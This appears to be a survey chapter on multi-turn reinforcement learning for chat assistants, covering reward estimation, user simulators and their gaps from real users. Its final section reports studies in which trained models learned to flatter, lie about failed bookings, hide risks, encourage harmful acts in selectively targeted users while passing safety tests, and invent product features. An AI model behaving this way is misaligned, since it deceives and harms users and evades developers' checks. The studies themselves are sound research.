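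The results also include preferences that a single score cannot represent. With a smaller judge, single-reply RLHF beat the untrained teacher in 83.6% of comparisons, and multi-turn RLHF beat it in 78.8%. From these two rates, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that multi-turn RLHF would win 42% of its comparisons with single-reply RLHF, but it won 60.1%.

Preferences of this kind are probably not the only reason for MTPO's success. In the car dealer environment, Shani and colleagues derived preferences from sale prices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which should suit a reward model. MTPO still reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for multi-turn RLHF. They suggest that preference models may generalise better to new conversations.

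### When estimates go stale

Shani and colleagues also tested a baseline that sampled future turns only before training the policy. For two replies to the same history, they continued both conversations to the end and asked Gemini which conversation was better. They trained a reward model for single replies on Gemini's choices, then used it to train the policy with ordinary RLHF. The reward model's estimates took future turns into account, but they stayed fixed while the policy changed.

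This baseline lost to every method that scored new, complete conversations during training. Multi-turn RLHF beat it in 59.2% of comparisons, MTPO in 60.4% and MTPO-τ in 63.4%. It won 48.5% of its comparisons with single-reply RLHF, so sampling the future once did no better than asking Gemini to predict it.

One explanation is that the estimates became outdated as training changed the policy. If a teacher initially leads discussions badly, the estimated reward for starting one is low. If that estimate stays fixed, it still discourages the teacher from starting discussions after it has learned to lead them well.

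The idea that fresh estimates matter is one of three conjectures from Shani and colleagues, who did not test them separately. Another is that a reward model has difficulty predicting how one reply affects a whole conversation. The third is that comparing replies only within the same history misses how they compare with other ways the conversation could have gone. The third is less convincing as a complete explanation because REFUEL also compares replies only within the same history and still improved the policy. REFUEL generates new conversations between rounds, which fits the first conjecture, but its tasks and models were different. A direct test would retrain the same reward model at different intervals and measure the change in results.

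### Refreshing the estimates

Reinforcement learning methods from 2025 and 2026 have often refreshed their estimates far more frequently than REFUEL's first experiment did. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), GRPO generates eight conversations of up to three turns from a real user's first message. Each policy update uses 56 new conversations, generated from seven first messages. *MIMESIS* also uses conversations from a recent version of the policy. By contrast, IterPO, the method for Meta's sales assistant, refreshed its Q-function only once per round of 400 conversations.

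Frequent updates take more compute, because every new set of conversations requires more calls to the simulator and the judge. Shani and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps at about ten seconds per step, or almost six days in total.

Training on new conversations does not correct a faulty reward, though. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model on new conversations with a simulated patient, it still learned to exploit the reward model by asking several questions in one message and offering the patient a list of options. It had learned to do the same when trained on single replies.

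Developers may therefore need to update the scoring model too. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) does this when training a user simulator. Every 25 steps, it retrains a small network that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Half of the network's training examples come from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, so it can learn the simulator's new faults without training only on those.

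### Limiting how far the policy moves

These methods use KL penalties for two purposes. A penalty for moving away from the current policy keeps the latest Q-values approximately valid during an update. REFUEL's derivation includes this penalty, and PPO's clipping rule has a similar purpose. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the total change over all updates, which helps preserve fluent language and other abilities.

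MTPO's theory includes one penalty for leaving the current policy and another for leaving the original model, but Shani and colleagues dropped the first in their experiments to save computation. They argue that the second already keeps training stable, though they expect that using both would work better. In their second experiment, Gao and colleagues generated new conversations for every batch of 32. On Anthropic's dialogues, they also added a penalty for leaving the original model because the policy was changing so often.

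Recent KL penalties are often small. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* and *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* both use a coefficient of 0.001. The GRPO loss in *MIMESIS* has clipping but no KL penalty. These settings are hard to compare because a penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards and how the software averages over tokens.

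Stopping training early is another way to limit the total change. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on airline and retail tasks, with a fixed DeepSeek model as the user, and reports every result at step 120. Using the same step for every method also makes the comparison fairer than choosing each method's best result afterwards.

### What Meta and NVIDIA report

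*MIMESIS*, from Meta, trains an assistant on the outcomes of whole conversations and adds feedback on individual tokens. Its user simulator writes a private thought before each message. After the conversation, a coaching model reads this thought and the simulated user's reaction, then writes a short note on how the assistant could have replied better. Training gives more weight to tokens in the original reply that are more probable with the note than without it.

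The assistant receives no notes when it is in use. Across nine other simulated users and eight environments, coaching raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1. The choice of simulator had a larger effect. Without coaching, the average was 26.1 after training against GPT-5.5, compared with 29.5 after training against Meta's own simulator.

NVIDIA's model report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a simpler use of conversation scores. For each customer service scenario, language models played the assistant, the user and the software tools in 16 conversations. An LLM judge checked the result and the steps that led to it. NVIDIA kept successful conversations as examples for the model to imitate, but dropped any scenario in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. The final collection had 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in five domains for the previous model. This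 method treats every reply in a successful conversation as equally good, including replies that did not help.

NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on recorded conversations, with a method described in *PivotRL* (2026). The procedure is:

1. Take the assistant's turns from successful recorded conversations.
2. At each turn, sample several new replies from the original policy and check whether they are acceptable.
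3. Keep difficult turns where some replies pass and others fail.
4. Train on new replies to these turns with GRPO and a KL penalty.

The check might accept a different tool call that has the same effect as the recorded one. It covers only the current reply, so it doesn't need a simulator to continue the conversation. The third step avoids wasted computation, because GRPO could learn nothing from 71% of randomly chosen turns in two test domains.

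This differs from REFUEL on both features that Gao and colleagues tested. The histories come from recorded conversations, so covariate shift remains possible, and the reward does not include what happens later. The recorded reply provides some indirect information about the future, since it came from a conversation that went well. But that success depended on the skill of whoever wrote the later replies, so the reward is not the Q-value of the policy being trained.

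The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-30B with τ²-Bench, a set of customer service tasks in which the assistant talks to a simulated user and operates software. They also measured the average change on other kinds of tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, after training in each of four domains.

| Version of Qwen3-30B | τ²-Bench | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.4% | – |
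| Imitating the recorded conversations | 58.4% | −9.5 points |
| PivotRL | 63.8% | +0.2 points |

Rewarding only exact copies of the recorded reply gave 57.3% on τ²-Bench, slightly below imitation, so accepting equivalent replies was essential.

The paper's theory may explain why the model kept its other abilities. With a pass-or-fail reward, the ideal update under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every acceptable reply by one factor and the probability of every unacceptable reply by another. For example, if acceptable replies have a total probability of 20% and the penalty's coefficient is 0.5, their total rises to 65%, but their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. Imitation instead pushes the model towards one particular wording.

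The results do not show whether PivotRL can replace training on complete conversations with users. It came close to full reinforcement learning with a quarter as many generated turns, but only on coding tasks, where simple imitation scored higher than PivotRL (37.4% compared with 32.7%).

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model for fast conversations. It lists a tool-calling environment whose source dataset is called "Conversational Tool Use Pivot", and the name suggests the same approach. The training samples eight replies per prompt and also includes RLHF.

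A check on the current reply works well when a tool call is either suitable or not. Clarifying questions are harder to score this way. If the recorded assistant correctly guessed what the user wanted, the check could reject a question that would have led to better results with most other users.

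## What happens when simulated users differ from real ones?

Forward sampling estimates how well a reply works with the simulator's users. If real users behave differently, sampling more continuations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for that difference.

In the football example, let $p$ be the probability that the user gives an informative answer to the clarifying question. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is worth

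$$0.9p + 0.5(1-p) - 0.1 = 0.4 + 0.4p.$$

With a fully cooperative simulator, $p$ is 1 and asking is worth 0.8. After 10,000 continuations, the standard error of this estimate is 0.003. But if only 20% of real users give informative answers, asking is worth 0.48 with real users, which is less than the 0.5 from answering at once. The simulator's estimate is then too high by 0.32, about 100 times its standard error.

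A simulator can also be too uncooperative, which in this example does more harm than being too cooperative. It can teach the policy to guess when it should ask, which loses up to 0.3 in reward, compared with at most 0.1 for asking when it should guess. If the delay from asking reduced the reward by more than 0.2, the overly cooperative simulator would do more harm.

### How simulated users behave

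Most user simulators are general-purpose assistants told to play a user. Developers trained these models to be clear, polite and helpful, and the models often stay that way in that role.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users, all about planning things such as trips and meals. People usually worked through a task step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start.

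In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how differences between simulated and real users affect the assistant's success. On 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer, and GPT-5.2 was always the assistant.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer |
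|---|---|---|
| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give details such as a full name, email address and order number all at once, so the assistant had to ask for less. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Training with such easy customers gives a policy little practice at finding missing information or dealing with anger. The people were following written instructions, so real customers may behave differently from both.

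Simulated users also make generous judges. GPT-5.1 rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale.

The assistant succeeded less often with four models that researchers had trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated role instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It scored 62.0 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

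### Different simulators and different people

The measured success rate also depends on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench and changed only the simulator. The assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many times the assistant succeeded, from zero to five, in five attempts with a simulated user. The average success rate with the simulator was therefore 50%. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%.

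The average success rates with simulated and real users are close, but the rates at individual difficulty levels are not. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this difference is probably regression to the mean, because five attempts give a poor estimate of a task's difficulty. The assistant may fail a task five times and still succeed on the sixth attempt with the same simulator.

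The gap also varied between groups. The table covers people aged 18 to 34, and its last column shows the average gap between their success rates and the simulator's across difficulty levels.

| Group | Success rate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
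| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Among Americans of all ages, the assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The differences between countries were not significant. A simulator can therefore match the average user fairly well but represent some groups much worse than others.

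Conversations with people and with simulators also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. An assistant trained with simulated users may get too little practice at noticing users' mistakes.

### Training assistants that differ only in their simulator

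These comparisons show that simulated users are unlike people, but not how much this harms an assistant trained with them. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and changing only the simulator. The judges and the reward stayed the same, and every simulator used Qwen2.5-14B:

- The role-playing simulator followed CollabLLM's instructions for simulated users and wrote every user message.
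- A second version started with real opening messages from WildChat and role-played the rest.
- A third version also received a random persona for each conversation, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator also started with real openings, but it had learned to write the user's side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

The first test was WildBench, which has 1,024 real conversations that were not in the training data. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. The win rates below compare each trained assistant with the original model and have a margin of error of about 2.7 points.

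| Simulator in training | Requirements met | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 7.9 points more of the requirements than the one trained with plain role-play. Real openings alone produced 3.0 points of that gain. The other 4.9 points came from more realistic messages later in the conversation.

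The advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing (12.9 points) and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two areas depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve the problem. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because WildBench's conversations come from the same source as the simulator's training data. The benchmark also tests only one reply per conversation.

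#### Larger simulators

The researchers then repeated the training with simulators of different sizes.

| Simulator in training | Win rate against original |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | 75.0% |
| Role-playing Qwen2.5-14B | 61.3% |
| Role-playing Qwen3-14B | 60.0% |
| Role-playing Qwen3-32B | 63.3% |

Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger model helps when it learns from human messages but not when it role-plays, though the results are slightly more mixed. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference to the fine-tuned simulator. With role-playing simulators, which here used real openings and personas, the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons (margin of error 2.7 points), so size may help slightly. But the assistant trained with Qwen3-32B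 still lost 57.4% of its comparisons with the one trained with the fine-tuned 14B simulator.

How well a simulator predicted real messages was an imperfect guide to its usefulness. Its perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 when it grew from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and only to 4.01 at 32 billion. Yet nearly all the improvement in the assistant came from the increase from 14 to 32 billion.

#### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

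Each assistant also talked to simulators it had not trained with, and judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on a different set of WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini.

| Simulator in the test | Original model | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
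| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

A developer who trained and tested with the role-playing simulator would see a 20-point gain and have no reason to try anything else. But when the fine-tuned simulator plays the user, the same assistant scores 9.6 points below the best assistant. In a similar comparison using the role-playing version with real openings, the difference also grew as conversations got longer.

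#### The study with people

Finally, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants. For at least five turns, they saw a reply from each assistant side by side, chose the better one and continued from it.

| Comparison | First assistant's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing, against original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned, against original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
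| Trained with fine-tuned, against trained with role-playing | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5, but participants showed no clear preference for the resulting assistant. They did prefer the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. They often described that assistant's writing as more personal and attentive to the conversation, although they sometimes preferred the alternative when they wanted something short.

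The study leaves two questions open. First, it included only the plain role-playing version, which also wrote its own opening messages, so we do not know how much of the difference would remain if both simulators used real openings. Second, participants chose between single replies in a conversation that both assistants had shaped, so we do not know which assistant would have produced the better result by itself. For example, a clarifying question can look worse than a full draft at that moment and still lead to a better text.

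### Why did CollabLLM help people?

CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, yet its users rated their documents higher and finished sooner than users of the original model. Suh and colleagues copied their role-playing simulator's instructions from CollabLLM, but the two projects differ in several other ways.

| | CollabLLM | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
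| Role-playing model | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Reward | Task score, length penalty and interactivity rating | Two judges' overall ratings |
| Score for each reply | Average over its own continuations | Final score of the whole conversation |
| What people compared | Conversations with one assistant each | Two replies at each turn |

A length penalty in the reward could explain part of the difference, because shorter replies can save people reading time even if the simulated users are unrealistic. How the assistants were compared may also matter, since choosing between two replies at every turn cannot show that one assistant would have finished sooner. The larger assistant may also have been better at using what it learned from users.

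Wu and colleagues did not vary the simulator, so we can't tell from their study whether a more realistic one would have helped more. A direct test would be to train two assistants with CollabLLM's reward, one using the original simulator and the other using a more realistic one, and have people complete whole conversations with each.

### Making simulators more realistic

#### Varied personas

Giving simulated users different personalities helps if the assistant can tell them apart. Suppose half of users always answer a clarifying question and half never do. If the assistant asks everyone, the average reward is 0.6. If users' first messages show which kind they are, the assistant can ask those who will answer and guess for the others, which raises the average to 0.65. An assistant trained with simulated users who all answer half the time would never learn to do this.

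In practice, the gains have been small. Personas added only 1.1 points on WildBench, and the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons against the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error.

Changing one trait can also make others less realistic. Zhou and colleagues used their findings about people to write a persona for GPT-5-mini. On 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap between its success rates and people's grew from 18 to 29 points. By contrast, Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups the simulator represented worst.

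#### Rewards for passing as human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator to write messages that a judge cannot tell from a real person's. The judge sees the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

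$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

With the cap at 5, the simulator gains nothing from seeming much more human than the real person. In early experiments without a cap, it learned to exploit the judge this way.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and asked 360 people to pick the real message in each pair. In chats with AI assistants, people picked the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a version trained only to imitate real messages. On Reddit discussions, the reward raised the rate from 41% to 50%.

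A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the Reddit result is a clear improvement, but for chats the simpler version was already as close to 50% as the study could measure. A score of 57% means that people took the simulated messages for real more often than the real ones, which the cap was supposed to prevent.

Passing this test also does not guarantee correct Q-values. A simulated user who always gives an informative answer can look human in any single conversation, because many people do answer. The error appears only when we compare how often simulated and real users answer across many conversations. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with their simulator, so we don't know how it would affect an assistant trained that way.

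#### Matching how conversations end

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare outcomes directly in *TRACER*. They trained a simulator on 8,040 real conversations between customers and businesses on a mobile app. They counted a conversation as successful if the customer gave their contact details, which real customers in the test set did 51.24% of the time.

Before each message, the simulator writes a reason and a number for how interested the customer is. After learning to imitate the recorded conversations, it trains further by talking to a fixed assistant. It gets one reward for ending at the same level of interest as the real customer and another for following a similar path there. To compare the paths, the method stretches or compresses them in time, so the simulator loses little reward if its customer becomes interested a turn later than the real one.

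| Simulator | Conversations that succeed | Outcome matches the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 5.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 79.7% | 58.4% |
| TRACER, imitation only | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| TRACER, full training | 50.5% | 79.2% |

Imitating real messages was not enough here, because the simulated customers still gave their details far too rarely. Such errors can also slow training. With a success rate of 5.8%, about 62% of GRPO's groups of eight would contain only failures and so provide no learning signal.

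People who tried to tell conversations simulated by TRACER from real ones were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues also used TRACER to rank seven assistants by success rate, and the ranking had a correlation of 0.955 with a ranking based on people playing customers. This is useful evidence that TRACER works with assistants other than the one it was trained with. They leave training assistants with TRACER to future work.

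#### Simulating difficult users

*MIMESIS* describes how Meta trained its own simulator in three stages:

1. The model learns to write the user's side of human conversations.
2. It learns to write a private thought before each message, using data in which people explained why they wrote their messages and how they reacted to the replies.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards realistic behaviour in a range of tasks. One of them covers 13 habits found in real conversations, such as hiding a requirement, gradually changing the request or avoiding a clarifying question.

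The third stage should help with simulators that are too cooperative, but it could also make $p$ too low. The reward depends on how convincingly the simulator shows a habit and whether it does so at a suitable moment, but not on how common the habit is among real users.

On τ-bench, a GPT-5.5 assistant had success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading general-purpose models played the user. With each purpose-built simulator, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with human users, which *MIMESIS* gives as 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues report the same figure for GPT-5.2. If it is the same measurement, part of the gap between simulated and human users comes from comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.2.

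The advantage of training with this simulator instead of GPT-5.5 (see the previous section) held under all nine test simulators, ranging from 1.5 to 4.6 points. This is encouraging because, in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, people preferred the assistant that did best with unfamiliar simulators. But one experiment is not enough to show that testing with several simulators can replace testing with people.

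### Keeping the simulator accurate during training

An initially accurate simulator can become less accurate as the policy changes, because the simulator then has to continue conversations unlike any in its data. This is covariate shift in the simulator rather than the policy, and training can make the problem worse by favouring replies that get unrealistically good reactions from simulated users.

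Errors also build up within a conversation. Suppose each simulated message has a 10% chance of being one that no real user would send. Then 81% of two-turn continuations would contain no such message, compared with 59% of five-turn ones. Suh and colleagues therefore propose starting partway through a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. Their experiments did this only for the opening message.

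The proposal has two drawbacks. A short window can miss the benefit of a clarifying question. The policy also trains on histories it would not have produced, which made the model worse at reasoning tasks in Gao and colleagues' experiment. So real histories can make the simulator more accurate but the training less relevant to the policy.

Suh and colleagues also suggest releasing the assistant from time to time, recording how people respond to it, and retraining the simulator on the new conversations. They did not test this either. Their assistant did score well with the second fine-tuned simulator, which was trained on conversations with newer models, so a simulator may remain useful when assistants change.

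In the football example, the developer doesn't know $p$. After asking 400 real users a clarifying question, the developer can estimate $p$ with a standard error of at most 0.025. That is enough to distinguish a value of 0.3, where asking is slightly better, from the break-even point of 0.25.

A developer with these new conversations could also learn from them directly with a Q-function, as IterPO does. The retrained simulator would still be useful for trying replies that nobody has received yet, but it has the least evidence about those replies.

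## Could a model raise its expected reward by manipulating users?

A model could raise its expected reward by manipulating users if the reward depends on what users later write, rate or do. A Q-value averages over the user's possible future messages, which are influenced by each reply. A reply can therefore have a high Q-value either because it solves the user's problem or because it changes the user, and training reinforces both in the same way. Neither a perfectly realistic user simulator nor training on real users would remove this incentive.

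Flattery can make a user rate the rest of the conversation more generously, and pressure can bring a sale sooner. A user who depends on the assistant returns more often, which counts as success if the developer rewards retention. An assistant can also lower expectations, for example by calling a task nearly impossible at the start so that a mediocre result earns a good rating. The policy can learn these tactics without planning them, simply by producing such a reply by chance and getting a high score for it.

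The problem is replies that raise the reward without helping the user. A developer can't solve it by forbidding all influence on users, because a good tutor also influences the student.

### When a better estimate makes things worse

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The assistant can point out the flaw or praise the plan. (These numbers are invented.)

| What the score measures | Point out the flaw | Praise the plan |
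|---|---|---|
| An expert's rating of the reply | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the business survives a year | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the developer rewards the thumbs-up and samples one continuation per reply, praise wins 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With 20 continuations per reply, it wins 99%. The extra samples make the estimate more accurate by reducing noise, but training then favors praise more consistently, which is worse for the user.

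The thumbs-up comes later than the expert's rating but is a worse guide to the user's interest. The survival of the business comes later still, and judging the replies by it ranks them correctly. Looking further ahead can therefore help or harm, depending on which later outcome the developer measures.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of such manipulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The 128,000 opening situations covered four settings.

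| Setting | Turns | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | 1 | Supporting a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | 2 | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
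| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The original model had safety training and rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice setting comes closest to the mechanism described above, because the reward for the first reply depends on what the user does before the next turn. However, the researchers assumed that users enjoy the harmful choice, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

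The researchers then made only some of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were willing, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else suitable advice. This model scored the same as the original on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A developer who checked only average behaviour would probably have missed the change.

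Two countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the safety tests. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

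All of these users were simulated, which could bias the results in either direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people are less sycophantic than the models they talk to, while simulated users are more sycophantic than those models. Simulated users may be too easy to please. But they also kept seeking a relationship with the assistant at a steady rate, however it responded, so a simulator like this could miss an assistant's gradual effect on a real person.

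### Short-term feedback also rewards flattery

The conversations in these experiments lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm. Their results show that rewarding users' approval is dangerous, but they don't show that looking far ahead is.

Ordinary training on single replies has the same weakness. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with the user over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such replies higher.

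In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

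Other evidence from real users is consistent with this. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training on a yes-or-no user signal raised positive feedback in live tests but also gave the model ways to game the signal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined Claude.ai conversations for signs that the assistant might undermine users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher rate of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

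A model can learn to deceive an audience without having a conversation. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions the readers preferred. After training, rates of deceptive or otherwise harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons.

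Some of these increases were small. False claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, which the paper's abstract reports as a 14.0% rise. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but in Llama's posts it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The trained Llama was also more persuasive to people, who chose its pitches 56.2% of the time.

Training on several turns doesn't change this if the reward still scores replies one by one. In the multi-turn experiment by Baldo and colleagues, for example, the reward was only the average score of the individual replies.

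### What a longer horizon could add

Some kinds of influence take longer than one reply to develop. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they used assistants that either sought or avoided a personal relationship. Relationship-seeking assistants made people more attached, even though the quality of the relationship declined over time. Distress at the thought of separation rose by 1.92 percentage points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking assistants.

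*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This correlation may not be causal, since users who were already attached may have prompted those messages. But a Q-function trained to predict conversation length would still learn the correlation and score romantic replies highly.

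A longer horizon can reward a model for making users dependent on it, which scoring a single reply would mostly not do. Rewarding return visits would not solve this problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic or a less sycophantic assistant. Those who used the sycophantic one trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict.

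The argument for looking ahead is that short-term ratings miss such harms. *Position* (2026) points out that asking people to compare replies within a single session favours immediate comfort, even when disagreement or discomfort would help the user more. A later measurement could reveal the harm if it tracks something other than how attached the user feels.

### Asking users after they see the consequences

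*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses simulated consequences to obtain better feedback. In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a user choose between three products, but only the chatbot can see their features. The user might, for example, need a television with 8K resolution.

Under ordinary training, a simulated user rates the chatbot immediately after deciding what to buy. Under RLHS, the user learns whether the product meets the requirement before giving the rating. The researchers also calculate the user's true utility, which is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable option.

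The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after PPO. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome, simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the outcome, simulated by Llama 2 7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced a chatbot that users were very satisfied with, although they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight feedback still helped when a small model simulated the outcomes less accurately.

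Liang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, used the chatbot, and then learned whether their purchase was suitable.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
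| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer might not notice the problem because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought (first row).

RLHS assumes that the chatbot's message cannot affect the facts in the simulation. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulator must still use the real specification. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation then create no incentive to lie, because lies cannot change those errors. The researchers could easily meet this condition because they had generated the product features themselves. In ordinary forward sampling, the user simulator and the judge receive the assistant's claims as input and may treat them as true.

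The mathematics also treats the user's preferences as fixed. If the chatbot persuades a user that 8K resolution was never important, the user may still be satisfied after a television without it arrives. Feedback given in hindsight can correct for false predictions about an outcome, but not for a change in the user's preferences.

The simulation must also extend far enough. For a discount factor $\gamma$ and $N$ steps of hindsight, Liang and colleagues prove that the error in comparing two policies is at most

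$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

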